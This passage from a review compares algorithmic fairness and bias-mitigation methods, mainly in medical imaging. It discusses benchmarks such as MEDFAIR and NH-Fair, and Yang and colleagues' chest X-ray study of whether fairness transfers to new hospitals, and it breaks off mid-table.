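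| Average rank | Worst-group AUC, ID | Worst-group AUC, OOD | AUC gap, ID | AUC gap, OOD | Overall AUC, ID | Overall AUC, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 2.79 | 1.75 | 6.41 | 6.00 | 2.80 | 1.38 |
| LAFTR | 4.55 | 6.38 | 5.58 | 8.19 | 5.25 | 5.38 |
| ODR | 4.79 | 5.12 | 5.71 | 4.81 | 4.74 | 5.06 |
| **ERM** | 5.12 | 3.88 | 5.64 | 5.94 | 4.63 | 3.81 |
| GroupDRO | 5.69 | 8.25 | 5.20 | 7.88 | 6.32 | 7.62 |
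| Resampling | 6.13 | 5.50 | 7.49 | 5.06 | 5.52 | 5.88 |
| CFair | 6.60 | 7.19 | 6.38 | 6.25 | 6.22 | 7.00 |
| LNL | 7.05 | 7.88 | 5.64 | 4.19 | 7.80 | 7.62 |
| Group-specific heads | 7.10 | 6.00 | 6.48 | 4.75 | 6.72 | 5.75 |
| SAM | 7.83 | 7.25 | 6.35 | 7.50 | 7.67 | 8.00 |
| EnD | 8.19 | 6.81 | 5.35 | 5.44 | 8.33 | 8.50 |

No algorithm significantly beat plain training (ERM) in any column. ERM ranked second on overall AUC both in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD). On worst-group AUC, it ranked fourth ID and second OOD. It ranked near the middle on the AUC gap, but all the ID ranks for the gap were between 5.2 and 7.5, close to the 6 expected from random ordering, so no algorithm reliably narrowed the gap.

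Results in single settings often differ greatly from these averages. All ten algorithms beat ERM on worst-group AUC on HAM10000 split by sex, but none did on a collection of about 300 lung scans split by sex. That test set had only about 60 patients, so luck probably played a large part. Resampling raised the worst group's AUC from 77.5 to 82.7 on HAM10000 split by age, but lowered it from 78.4 to 61.2 on CheXpert split by age. A paper that tested resampling only on HAM10000's skin images could therefore accurately report that it helped.

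SWAD comes closest to an exception, beating ERM on worst-group AUC in 14 of the 18 ID settings and seven of the eight OOD settings. The lead was not statistically significant, although a test that compares eleven algorithms on so few settings can miss a real difference. SWAD does not use group information, so if its lead is real, it supports better general training and offers little support for the methods designed to make models fairer.

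The OOD evidence is much more limited, because its eight settings come from two pairs of datasets. Six move between CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, in one direction or the other, and two move from 1.5-tesla brain scans to a set of fewer than 200 3-tesla scans. Some advantages over ERM did disappear on the new dataset. When the team trained on CheXpert and split patients by age, six algorithms beat ERM's worst-group AUC on held-out CheXpert images. On MIMIC-CXR, only SWAD was still ahead, by 0.2 points. LAFTR went from 5.1 points above ERM to 0.4 below, and GroupDRO from 1.6 above to 6.2 below.

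Zong and colleagues suggest that targeted methods struggle because real data mix several sources of bias and each method addresses only one. Fixing one problem can also make another worse. For example, if the labels of older patients contain more mistakes, resampling trains the network on those mistakes more often. SWAD may rank well because it assumes nothing about the cause of the bias. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison cannot confirm it because almost every dataset has at least two of these sources of bias. Zong and colleagues also point out that some of the algorithms were not designed for medical images.

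### A stricter test with newer methods

*MEDFAIR* covered only medical images, and better methods may have appeared since 2022. NH-Fair, a benchmark that Tan and colleagues published in February 2026, addresses both limitations. It covers four datasets of photographs of people, two of skin images, and Waterbirds, which has bird photographs whose backgrounds are misleading clues to the species. Its 13 methods include recent ones such as DFR, MCDP and OxonFair. For each method on each dataset, the team searched separately for the best optimiser, learning rate, weight decay and method-specific settings. They averaged results over five runs and used more than 10,000 GPU hours.

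They also set a stricter standard, which they call fairness without harm. A method has to narrow the gap without leaving any group worse off than under ERM:

$$R_a(h) \le R_a(h_{\text{ERM}}) \quad \text{for every group } a$$

Here $R_a$ is the average loss in group $a$. The team first picked the ERM model whose two group scores came closest to the best score that any ERM model achieved for each group. They then ranked the models from every other method against it. Their first choice was a model that improved both groups' scores, and if there were several, they chose the one with the smallest gap. If there were none, they looked for a model that improved the worse-served group's score but worsened the other's. Their last choice was the least harmful of the models that worsened both.

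This procedure gives every method a good chance to improve on ERM, yet most did not. RandAugment, a general-purpose method, improved both groups' scores on all seven datasets. The other 12 methods give 83 comparisons with ERM on test data rather than 84, because OxonFair could not run on FairFace. In 22 of these, both groups did better than under ERM, and in 39 both did worse. In nine, the worse-served group gained while the other lost, and in 13 the reverse happened. The counts show how rarely the methods helped both groups, but they are a poor measure of how much harm the methods did, because many of the differences are smaller than a point.

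No method was consistently best. For each dataset, the next table shows which of the 11 methods that use group labels did best for the worst-off group, and how badly that method did on other datasets. Scores are accuracy, or AUC for the two skin datasets.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Groups | Best method | Worst-group score compared with ERM | Same method's poorest result elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
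| CelebA | Wavy hair | Men, women | DFR | +0.02 | −3.89 (FairFace) |
| UTKFace | Gender | White, other | FSCL | +0.84 | −1.70 (FairFace) |
| FairFace | Ethnicity | Men, women | Group-specific heads | +0.27 | −19.75 (Waterbirds) |
| Facet | Visible face | Men, women | LAFTR | +4.35 | −2.99 (HAM10000) |
| HAM10000 | Malignant lesion | Younger, older | Bias Mimicking | +1.82 | −1.58 (Facet) |
| Fitzpatrick17k | Malignant lesion | Lighter, darker skin | MCDP | +2.10 | −6.63 (CelebA) |
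| Waterbirds | Bird type | Land, water background | OxonFair | +5.32 | −0.84 (HAM10000) |

A different method won on each of the seven datasets, and each winner did worse than ERM on another dataset, so these results give little basis for choosing a method for a new one. The gains in the table are also somewhat inflated, because the best of 11 methods will usually beat ERM a little by luck. Using the same rank tests as *MEDFAIR*, Tan and colleagues concluded that most fairness-specific methods do not significantly outperform a carefully tuned ERM when accuracy is also considered. Methods that penalise gaps directly did score well on demographic parity and equalised odds, but often with lower accuracy.

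An earlier study, *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Improving the Fairness of Image Classification Models* (Yang, 2024), compared 13 methods on three image datasets and also found that their performance varied substantially with the dataset and the sensitive attribute. Yang took this as a sign that many methods overfit particular datasets. Methods that alter the training data did best overall. This fits RandAugment's strong results in NH-Fair, but resampling also alters the training data, and it improved both groups on only two of NH-Fair's seven datasets.

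### Larger models and foundation models

Small networks and narrow training data may cause the gaps, in which case a large enough model would close them without any mitigation. Tan and colleagues tested this with large vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. They asked, for instance, whether the person in a photo had wavy hair, without training the models on the task. On UTKFace, all four models they compared directly with ERM were more accurate for the worse-served group, at 95.8% to 96.9% compared with ERM's 91.8%. On CelebA, all four were less accurate for that group, at 32.7% to 80.5% compared with 83.8%. ERM had an advantage because it had learned from each dataset's own labels and could pick up, for example, what the annotators counted as wavy.

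Comparing models within a family avoids that problem. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with the gap in brackets, averaged over the datasets.

| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (7, 13 and 34 billion parameters) | 66.1 (3.9) | 66.6 (5.7) | 66.9 (7.3) |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7, 32 and 72 billion) | 75.7 (2.9) | 68.2 (7.7) | 76.3 (3.4) |
| Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion) | 61.6 (10.5) | 72.6 (2.1) | 74.4 (3.2) |
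| Llama (3.2 with 11 and 90 billion; 4 Scout with 109 billion) | 69.3 (10.1) | 70.5 (11.1) | 76.1 (5.1) |

Model size had no consistent effect on the gap. The gap grew steadily with size in LLaVA and moved up and down in the other families, and changing family generally made more difference than changing size. The worst-off group did best with the largest model in every family, but in LLaVA and Qwen it beat the smallest by less than a point. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the result may not hold for later ones.

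Two debiasing methods also did little to improve fairness in CLIP, an older model that matches images with captions. On CelebA, one reduced the gap from 16.0 to 15.6 points and the other to 13.7, but worst-group accuracy fell slightly with both.

*FairMedFM* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is the main benchmark of this kind in medicine. It tests 20 foundation models, networks trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks, on 17 medical imaging datasets. In diagnosis, the AUC gap between men and women averaged more than 5 points. Different models tended to perform better for the same sex on a given dataset. On MIMIC-CXR, for example, most did better for women. This pattern suggests that much of the disparity comes from the data.

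The test of mitigation was smaller. For diagnosis it covered three methods and three datasets. One way of adapting the models was LoRA, which adds a small number of trainable weights to a network and freezes the rest. These are the AUCs with LoRA:

| Training | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA alone | 83.25 | 81.30 | 1.95 |
| LoRA with GroupDRO | 79.95 | 78.73 | 1.22 |
| LoRA with resampling | 84.32 | 82.46 | 1.86 |
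| LoRA with LAFTR | 80.08 | 80.70 | 0.62 |

LAFTR cut the gap by two thirds but made predictions worse for both sexes. GroupDRO narrowed the gap less and worsened predictions more, lowering the AUC by 3.3 points for women and 2.6 for men. Resampling raised the AUC by about a point for both sexes, a better result than the paper's summary, "not always effective", might suggest. But in linear probing, where training changes only a new final layer, resampling raised the AUC by 0.5 points for women and lowered it by 0.6 for men.

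Jin and colleagues also tested three methods on segmentation, which means outlining a structure in an image. One of them, FEBS, changes how much each group's errors count in the loss. It raised average overlap with the correct outline from 90.9% to 91.6% and cut the gap between groups from 0.10 to 0.02 points, though the gap was already small.

*FairLLaVA* (2026), a later paper, is more favourable to mitigation. It presents a fairness-aware way to fine-tune assistants that write chest X-ray reports. On PadChest, a collection of X-rays, the method substantially reduced gaps by age and gender while keeping report quality close to that of the best existing model. The paper also shows that small gaps can be misleading. Several general-purpose and medical models had small gaps on MIMIC-CXR because their reports were poor for every group.

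### Student records and image outlines

Knowledge tracing software predicts whether a student will answer the next question correctly, and tutoring systems use its predictions to decide what the student should practise. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether bias mitigation helps in knowledge tracing. They trained four deep architectures on 15.9 million answers from the mathematics platform Eedi and on 166,875 assessment submissions from the Open University. They trained each architecture with ordinary training, with reweighting, and with adversarial training that used a gradient reversal layer.

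Their measure of unfairness is ABROCA, the area between two groups' ROC curves. An ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, and AUC is the area under it. ABROCA captures differences that AUC can miss, because two curves that cross can have equal AUCs even though the groups fare differently at most thresholds.

On Eedi, all four architectures predicted less accurately for students who qualified for free school meals or similar support. ABROCA was 0.018 for three architectures and 0.023 for AKT, the most accurate of the four. On both datasets, reweighting and adversarial training changed ABROCA by at most 0.0015, except for adversarial training of AKT on the Open University data. There, ABROCA for gender fell from 0.019 to 0.004, but AUC fell from 0.839 to 0.711. The drop in ABROCA was not statistically significant, because the curves of such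 a weak model are noisy.

A null result for adversarial training means little if the adversary never worked. An adversary that does no better than guessing may be faulty, or the features may contain no information about the group. Dang and colleagues checked by varying $\lambda$, the strength of the reversal. At full strength ($\lambda$ = 1), the adversary's loss was within 0.005 of what guessing from the groups' sizes would give. At $\lambda$ = 0.1, the adversary attached to DKT, the simplest architecture, reached a loss of 0.666 on gender, compared with 0.692 for guessing. So the adversary could learn when the reversal was weak, and reversal at full strength suppressed what it learned.

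The check has limits. AKT's adversary stayed at chance even at $\lambda$ = 0.1, so a fault there is harder to rule out. A separate, stronger predictor might still find the group in the features. If the features do carry little information about the group, the disparity must have another source, and Dang and colleagues suggest noisier labels or less data for some groups. They did not test group-specific thresholds.

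The choice of architecture made more difference than either mitigation method. AKT learns a difficulty value for every question, which raised its AUC on Eedi by about 4 points and its ABROCA by about 28%. Both increases disappeared when only that component was removed. So a more accurate plain model can have a larger gap between groups. Poorer students probably still got better predictions from AKT than from the other architectures, since their AUC deficit grew by only half a point while overall AUC rose by four.

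In image segmentation, annotators label images by drawing outlines, which may be less accurate for some groups. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, simulated this with 30,000 face photographs. They shrank the outlines of some or all of the women, left the men's unchanged, and scored the trained models against the original outlines. The score is the area that the predicted and original outlines share, as a percentage of the total area they cover.

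After the team shrank half the women's outlines, plain training (ERM) scored 93.1% on average, with a gap of 5.5 points in favour of men. Nine alternatives, including fairness penalties, adversarial training and losses designed for noisy labels, left gaps of 5.5 to 7.9 points. The team's own method, the subgroup-conditioned decoder, cut the gap to 0.5 points and raised the average to 96.8%. When all the women's outlines were shrunk, the decoder cut the gap from 21.0 points to 8.9.

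The decoder keeps information about the group, which adversarial training would try to remove. During training, each group has its own scaling and shift of the network's features, so the network can learn how annotators outlined that group. At prediction time, the network applies the men's scaling and shift to everyone, so it outlines women in the more accurate style used for men. This requires knowing which group has the better labels. An automatic version picks the group with the lower loss early in training, but a low loss may only mean that the group's images are easier.

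The evidence that standard methods fail is weaker on the study's other data. On skin lesions, ERM scored 19.6 points higher for lighter skin than for darker skin, and the standard methods reduced this gap to between 13.0 and 14.7 points. Their average scores fell by one to two points, so results for lighter skin got worse. On microscope images of cells, fairness penalties and feature matching did beat ERM by a small margin, reducing the gap from 4.4 points to between 3.4 and 3.9 and slightly improving the average.

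### Results that point the other way

Recent chest X-ray studies disagree. *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) introduced a method that reduced the equalised-odds gap from 15.4 points under ERM to 10.9, and the AUC gap from 6.0 to 5.0, averaged over four diagnostic tasks. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) compared six strategies across 15 findings and found no significant difference in how much AUC varied between groups (p = 0.32). The first result needs confirmation on other data, because it comes from the inventors' own tests and methods in *MEDFAIR* often ranked well on one dataset and poorly on the next.

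Larger gains appear when researchers divide people into finer groups. *CIFA* (2026) covers face analysis and defines groups by combinations of attributes and context. On UTKFace, weighting the loss by group raised worst-group accuracy from 65.9% to 74.2%, and GroupDRO reduced the gap between overall and worst-group accuracy from 26.4 points to 16.7. Tan and colleagues divided UTKFace into only two groups, and their ERM scored 91.8% on the group with lower accuracy, which left much less room for improvement. A comparison based on broad groups may therefore understate what mitigation can do for small ones. Like the benchmarks, *CIFA* found that no strategy was best across datasets and architectures.

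Bias mitigation helps most on datasets with a strong spurious correlation. In *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?* (2025), DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 62.3% to 75.2% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 83.1% on CelebA, while lowering average accuracy by about three points. GroupDRO did nearly as well. Luck or poor tuning is unlikely to explain gains this large.

Part of the disagreement comes from how studies define groups. Research on spurious correlations usually defines them by label and attribute together, so blond men form one group and other men another. Tan and colleagues define them by attribute alone, so all men form one group. A model that misclassifies most blond men can still do well on that group, because few men are blond. This difference in definition probably explains much of why their ERM reached 84.2% accuracy for the worst group on Waterbirds, compared with 62.3%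 in the other study.

Tan and colleagues also argue that a misleading background may be easier to correct than the subtler disparities between groups of people, and advise against relying on datasets like Waterbirds to judge fairness methods. In their results, 10 of the 13 methods improved on ERM for the worse-served group on Waterbirds, but only two did on CelebA, neither by more than 0.13 points.

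## The view that mitigation works on familiar data but does not transfer

Yang and colleagues agree that fairness often fails at a new hospital, but they disagree that mitigation achieves little everywhere. In their chest X-ray study, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2024, several methods closed large gaps between groups with little loss of AUC when the test patients came from the same source as the training data. At other hospitals the models stayed accurate, but a model's fairness at the first hospital did not reliably predict its fairness at the next. This matters in practice because hospitals often use models built on other hospitals' patients.

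### How the study worked

The team trained on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 357,167 chest X-rays from Boston. Each network learned to predict one of four labels: fluid around the lungs (effusion), a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) or "No Finding" (nothing abnormal). The sensitive attributes were age, race, sex, and sex and race combined. The six algorithms were ERM, resampling, GroupDRO, DANN, CDANN and a moving average of the network's weights. The team trained each combination of label, attribute and algorithm with 12 random hyperparameter settings and three seeds, for a total of 4 × 4 × 6 × 12 × 3 = 3,456 networks. Training stopped once the worst group's validation AUC stopped improving, so even ERM used group information to decide when to stop.

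The study measures the fairness gap as the difference between groups in the rate of the error most likely to leave a sick patient untreated. For the three diseases, this is the false negative rate (FNR), the share of sick patients the model misses. For "No Finding", it is the false positive rate, because a false positive is a sick patient the model labels healthy. The team set the decision threshold to maximise the F1 score, which balances catching sick patients against avoiding false alarms.

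Each gap compares two groups: Black and White patients, women and men, Black women and White men, or people aged 18 to 40 and people aged 80 to 100. The age comparison uses only the youngest and oldest groups, which helps explain why the age gaps are so large. It leaves out people between 40 and 80, who account for 71% of MIMIC-CXR images.

For the OOD tests, the team applied the networks unchanged to five other collections.

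| Collection | Location | Images | Aged 80 to 100 | No Finding | Pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (training) | Boston | 357,167 | 15.1% | 39.8% | 3.4% |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 222,792 | 16.0% | 10.0% | 8.7% |
| NIH | Bethesda | 112,120 | 0.9% | 53.8% | 4.7% |
| SIIM | Bethesda | 11,582 | 0.9% | No label | 28.4% |
| PadChest | Alicante | 144,478 | 22.6% | 34.9% | 0.3% |
| VinDr | Hanoi | 6,354 | 5.1% | 41.2% | 0.7% |

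In statistical tests, the collections differed from MIMIC-CXR in both labels and images, and most demographic groups differed too. The study therefore resembles real deployment, where several kinds of shift occur together, but a failure of fairness cannot be attributed to any one of them.

### Results on familiar data

Yang and colleagues suspected that the networks were using demographic traits as shortcuts to a diagnosis. They froze each network's features, trained a simple classifier to predict the patient's group from them, and used the classifier's AUC to measure how much group information the features contained. Networks trained only to detect disease encoded a good deal about age, race and sex.

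Networks that encoded more demographic information also tended to have larger fairness gaps. Across networks with different settings, the correlation between the two was 0.82 for "No Finding" and age, 0.81 for cardiomegaly and age, 0.71 for effusion and race, and 0.59 for pneumothorax and sex, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. This fits the shortcut explanation but does not prove it. The team acknowledge that a network can encode age without using it, and a setting such as the strength of regularisation could affect both the encoding and the fairness gap.

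*Drop the shortcuts* (Wang, Kuo and colleagues, 2024) provides some experimental evidence for the link. The researchers trained networks, without using group labels, on chest X-rays that they had rotated, sheared, shrunk or bent with a fisheye effect. The distortions made it harder for a network to identify a patient's demographics, and cut disparities in error rates by about 5% between racial groups, 14% between age groups and 22% between the sexes. Training on distorted images also makes overfitting harder, so the fairness gain may not have come from the loss of demographic information. RandAugment, which later did so well in Tan and colleagues' benchmark, uses similar distortions.

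In Yang and colleagues' study, plain training produced gaps of up to 30 points between age groups. For cardiomegaly, the false negative rates of the youngest and oldest groups differed by 20 points. Some GroupDRO and DANN networks closed this gap at a similar AUC, and the pattern held for other diseases and attributes. Resampling narrowed gaps only in some cases. The Pareto front, which shows the smallest gap available at each level of AUC, was steep, so a small drop in AUC could allow a large reduction in the gap.

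A 20-point gap in miss rates can close with little change in AUC, because a shared threshold can produce unequal miss rates even when the model ranks patients equally well in both groups. Group-specific thresholds might close the gap without retraining, but the six algorithms did not include them. The smaller gap alone also does not show how much of the change came from levelling down, that is, from worse results for the better-served group.

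The team also repeated the comparison on eye and skin images. In 6,800 eye photographs, the miss rate for retinopathy differed by 43 percentage points between people aged 18 to 40 and those aged 60 to 80, and mitigation again reduced the gap with little reduction in AUC. In 32,259 skin images, the gaps were below 2 points, and most models, including those trained plainly (ERM), had good accuracy and small gaps. The skin results are therefore consistent with the view that plain training is good enough, at least where there is little unfairness to remove.

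### What the fairer models lost

Closing these gaps made the models worse in ways that AUC does not measure. In a well-calibrated model, about 30% of the patients given a 30% risk are ill. For "No Finding", networks with smaller fairness gaps had larger differences in calibration error between groups. The correlation between the two gaps was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex, −0.64 for race and −0.45 for sex and race combined. For both "No Finding" and effusion, fairer networks also had lower F1 scores and lower average precision, which summarises the share of flagged cases that are correct across all thresholds.

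The loss of calibration is partly unavoidable when disease is more common in one group. Suppose the pneumonia model from the earlier examples met equalised odds exactly, flagging 90% of sick patients and 5% of healthy ones in both age groups. If 20% of younger patients and 25% of older ones have pneumonia, then 82% of the flagged younger patients and 86% of the flagged older ones would have it, so a flag would mean a higher risk for an older patient. Equal error rates and equal calibration are mathematically incompatible when prevalence differs, unless the predictions are perfect. A hospital that uses the scores as probabilities may reasonably prefer calibration to a smaller gap in missed cases.

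### Results at other hospitals

Accuracy transferred well to the external X-rays. For every combination of task and attribute, networks with a high AUC on MIMIC-CXR tended to have a high AUC there too.

Fairness was much less predictable. For each of the 16 combinations, the team correlated the networks' fairness gaps on MIMIC-CXR with their gaps on the pooled external data. For effusion and age, the correlation was 0.98, so the network chosen as fairest on MIMIC-CXR would also have been near the fairest on the external data. For pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so networks that were fairer on MIMIC-CXR tended to be less fair on the external data. Five of the 16 correlations were negative, and another three were between 0 and 0.5.

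In the other eight combinations, half of the total, fairness did carry over to a moderate degree. Local fairness therefore transfers unreliably, which is a weaker claim than the study's heading, "Local fairness does not transfer under distribution shift". The difference may not matter much to a hospital about to install a model, because it cannot tell from the Boston data which half its case belongs to.

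The best trade-offs between accuracy and fairness often did not transfer either. When the team predicted cardiomegaly and compared racial groups, networks on the Pareto front for MIMIC-CXR were often not on the front for external data.

### Splitting the gap into its parts

To see where a new gap comes from, Yang and colleagues split it into the gap that already existed and the change that the new hospital brought. Let $L(g, D)$ be a fixed model's error rate for group $g$ on dataset $D$, with $S$ for the source of the training data and $T$ for the new hospital. Each group's error rate at the new hospital is its old rate plus some change:

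$$L(g, T) = L(g, S) + \Delta_g$$

Subtracting this equation for group 2 from the one for group 1 gives

$$\underbrace{L(g_1,T) - L(g_2,T)}_{\text{OOD gap}} = \underbrace{L(g_1,S) - L(g_2,S)}_{\text{ID gap}} + \underbrace{\Delta_{g_1} - \Delta_{g_2}}_{\text{unequal effect of the shift}}$$

The gap between two groups' error rates changes only when the shift to new data affects one group's error rate more than the other's. If the shift raises both rates by five points, the gap stays the same.

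The worked example is a network trained without bias mitigation to predict "No Finding" on CheXpert and then tested on X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. On CheXpert, the false positive rates (the share of ill patients labelled healthy) of women and men differed by −0.1 points, which was not statistically significant. On MIMIC-CXR, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men. The formula gives −0.1 + 3.9 − 0.8 = 3.0 points, slightly below the reported gap of 3.2. The figures would match if the CheXpert gap were +0.1, so the paper may have subtracted the sexes in the other order there. Either way, nearly all of the new gap came from the larger increase for women.

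This network was fair on CheXpert without mitigation. A method designed only to shrink the CheXpert gap would have had almost nothing to correct, and the three-point gap on MIMIC-CXR could still have appeared.

The change in the prevalence of "No Finding" between the collections, from 10.0% to 39.8%, cannot explain the gap by itself. Asiaee and Aryan proved that a fixed model's false positive rate in each group does not change when only prevalence changes. Something else must have changed, such as the appearance of disease, the labelling, or the mix of conditions. The mix of conditions is a plausible cause, because the false positive rate for "No Finding" is calculated over everyone with any abnormality, and a model will miss more abnormalities at a hospital that sees more faint ones.

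Part of the damage may come from the threshold. An earlier version of the study, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), plots the ROC curves for this example and attributes the higher false positive rates to a shift in the network's operating point, the point on each curve set by its threshold. A hospital could choose a new threshold using data from its own patients, which would lower the false positive rates for both sexes, though not necessarily by the same amount.

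The formula also helps explain the negative correlations. Suppose that moving any model to a new hospital raises its miss rate for younger patients by 10 points and leaves its rate for older patients unchanged.

| Model | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| A | Misses older patients more often, by 8 points | Misses younger patients more often, by 2 points |
| B | Misses older patients more often, by 4 points | Misses younger patients more often, by 6 points |
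| C | No gap | Misses younger patients more often, by 10 points |

Model C is the fairest at the first hospital and the least fair at the second, and the gaps at the two hospitals have a correlation of −1. Real shifts affect different models differently, so real correlations are less extreme. Model A does well at the second hospital only because two unrelated disadvantages happen to cancel.

The decomposition is an arithmetic identity that holds for any model and any pair of datasets. It shows which group's performance fell more, but not why. It also requires labelled data from patients at the new hospital, so it can identify a problem only after a trial there.

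### Choosing a model before seeing the new hospital

Yang and colleagues then looked for a way to pick a model using only the original data. They discarded networks whose validation AUC was more than 5% below that of the best ERM network and tried eight selection rules on the rest. One rule, for example, took the network with the smallest fairness gap on familiar data, and another took the one whose features were least useful for predicting the patient's group. They compared each rule's choice with the "oracle" choice, the network that was fairest at the new hospital. A rule's score was how many points larger its network's fairness gap was there than the oracle's, averaged over 42 combinations of external collection, task and attribute.

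Networks that encoded the least group information had smaller fairness gaps on external data, on average, than networks chosen for the smallest gap on familiar data. This held whether the team measured encoding by accuracy or by AUC. In a separate comparison, the team selected the network with the smallest gap on familiar data from each of six algorithms, and the networks trained with DANN had the lowest average out-of-distribution gap.

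The shortcut explanation would predict this result. If age and disease are correlated in Boston but not in Hanoi, a network that cannot detect age cannot apply the Boston correlation to patients in Hanoi. But this reasoning is open to dispute. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* argues that removing demographic information can create bias when disease rates differ between groups.

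The size of DANN's advantage is harder to judge than its direction. The p-value for DANN against ERM is about $10^{-117}$, but a p-value does not measure the size of a difference, and this one is probably so small more because of the 1,000 resamples than the 42 combinations. In *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, an MIT News article on the research, Trafton describes the adversarially trained models as only slightly fairer on new patients than those trained with methods such as GroupDRO.

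The 42 combinations are also less varied than they might seem. CheXpert is the only external collection that records race, so every external result on race comes from it, and SIIM has labels only for pneumothorax. The total therefore appears to consist of 16 combinations from CheXpert, eight each from NIH, PadChest and VinDr, and two from SIIM.

Some combinations of dataset, disease and age group include very few patients. If pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) were equally common at all ages, VinDr would contain about two X-rays showing it in people aged 80 to 100. With two cases, the miss rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so one image could create or remove a large fairness gap. This noise probably accounts for some of the apparent failure to transfer, although pooling the external collections reduces the noise in the 16 correlations.

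Haoran Zhang, one of the study's lead authors, said in Trafton's article that hospitals should test any outside model on their own patients, and train their own models when they have enough data. The paper adds that hospitals should keep monitoring each group's results after they install a model, and notes that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require external validation of clinical AI at the time.

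### Where this conflicts with MEDFAIR

*MEDFAIR* found no method that significantly beat ERM on familiar or new data. Both studies tested resampling and GroupDRO and used some of the same X-rays, but they differ in several ways that affect their conclusions.

| | Yang and colleagues | MEDFAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Main fairness measure | Gap in missed cases at one threshold | AUC gap and worst-group AUC |
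| Comparison on familiar data | All trained networks, plotted by gap and AUC | Each algorithm's average rank over 18 settings |
| Comparison on new data | Each algorithm's average excess gap over an oracle, in 42 combinations | Each algorithm's average rank over eight settings |
| Network that represents an algorithm | Smallest familiar gap, if AUC is close to ERM's best | Best worst-group AUC on the Pareto front |
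| Adversarial methods | DANN, CDANN | LAFTR, CFair, LNL |
| External data | Five X-ray collections | One pair of X-ray collections and one pair of brain scan collections |

The same networks could produce both familiar-data results because the two studies use different measures. Suppose DANN closes a 20-point gap in missed cases but leaves each group's AUC the same as under ERM. Yang and colleagues would count that as a success, while DANN and ERM would tie on *MEDFAIR*'s main measures.

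Mitigation can improve one fairness measure and worsen another in the same model, so a benchmark's result can depend on which measure it uses. In *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, a 2026 study of pneumonia detection, adversarial training reduced the AUC gap between men and women to 0.003, compared with 0.027 for balanced sampling alone. Combining the two also reduced the excess of false alarms among women, but it widened the gap in sensitivity (the true positive rate) because detection improved more for men.

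The studies also test their algorithms for different things. *MEDFAIR* tests whether one algorithm outranks the others consistently enough to recommend it for medical imaging in general. Yang and colleagues show that, on familiar data, some of the thousands of networks they trained have small gaps and good AUC. A hospital that is free to tune and choose can benefit from such networks even if no algorithm produces them on every dataset. Selection adds to the difference in results, because picking the best worst-group AUC does not favour networks with equal miss rates, while Yang and colleagues' rule does.

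The results on familiar data are compatible. The disagreement about new data is more serious, because Yang and colleagues report a consistent advantage for DANN over ERM there. *MEDFAIR* did not include DANN, and the results for its three adversarial methods do not clearly support that finding. On the OOD AUC gap, LNL had the best average rank of all eleven algorithms and LAFTR the worst. Both methods hide group information, which suggests that hiding it is not enough to make fairness transfer. The disagreement may be partly due to the studies' different measures and the small number of OOD settings in *MEDFAIR*. Resolving it would require scoring the same networks on both measures.

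### Tests of transfer since 2025

Later studies have tried other models and other kinds of data. The most favourable to mitigation is *AdFair-CLIP* (2025), which applies adversarial training to CLIP-style models for chest X-rays. It reports improvement over ordinary CLIP, averaged across five fairness metrics. For FairCLIP, an existing method, the improvement on race fell from 34% without further training to 14% after transfer learning. The new method still improved on ordinary CLIP by 32% for both race and gender after transfer learning. These results come from the method's inventors, and transfer learning usually involves some further training on new data, which makes it an easier test than applying a model unchanged.

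Kumar and Rose (2026), in *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*, used hospital records instead of images to predict which heart failure patients would die in hospital. The inputs included age, vital signs and blood tests. They trained one set of models on 43,663 hospital stays in Boston and another on 23,566 at Stanford between 2016 and 2019. They tested both sets on Stanford patients from 2021 to 2024, which meant a new hospital for the first set and only a later period for the second.

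They tried reweighting, oversampling and two ways of generating synthetic patients, each with logistic regression, random forests and a small neural network. No technique consistently raised AUC within racial and ethnic groups, whichever hospital supplied the training data, and some lowered it. The task was hard because some groups were very small. The Boston data include 29,614 stays by White patients and 45 by Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander patients, so balancing the two by oversampling means repeating each of the 45 about 658 times, and a model trained this way can easily learn the peculiarities of those few records.

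Some gains appeared at particular thresholds. With reweighting and oversampling, the share of deaths caught by the Boston-trained logistic regression rose by up to three percentage points in some groups, but the gain disappeared when Kumar and Rose chose the threshold to maximise accuracy on the training data. For the Stanford-trained random forest, the same techniques raised precision and the share of deaths caught by up to 15 percentage points in some groups. That improvement lasted several years at one hospital, which is consistent with mitigation working better on patients similar to those in the training data. But the Stanford models caught fewer than 5% of deaths without augmentation, so a fairer version could still have little clinical use.

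Most of these models showed no consistent local gain, so the results also do not show such a gain disappearing at a new hospital. Kumar and Rose's simulations suggest one reason why there was no consistent gain. Reweighting and oversampling raised the underrepresented group's AUC when the relationship between inputs and outcome differed between groups, but balancing only added noise when that relationship was the same.

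In *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025), Lee, Puyol-Anton and colleagues provide a clearer case of a gain that failed to transfer. They trained networks to outline the heart's chambers and muscle on MRI scans from UK Biobank. To make the bias large enough to study, they used scans from 4,221 White people and only 15 Black people. The scores are Dice coefficients, which measure the overlap between the predicted and correct outlines on a scale from 0 to 1.

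| Test set and training | White | Black | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank, plain training | 0.896 | 0.846 | 0.050 |
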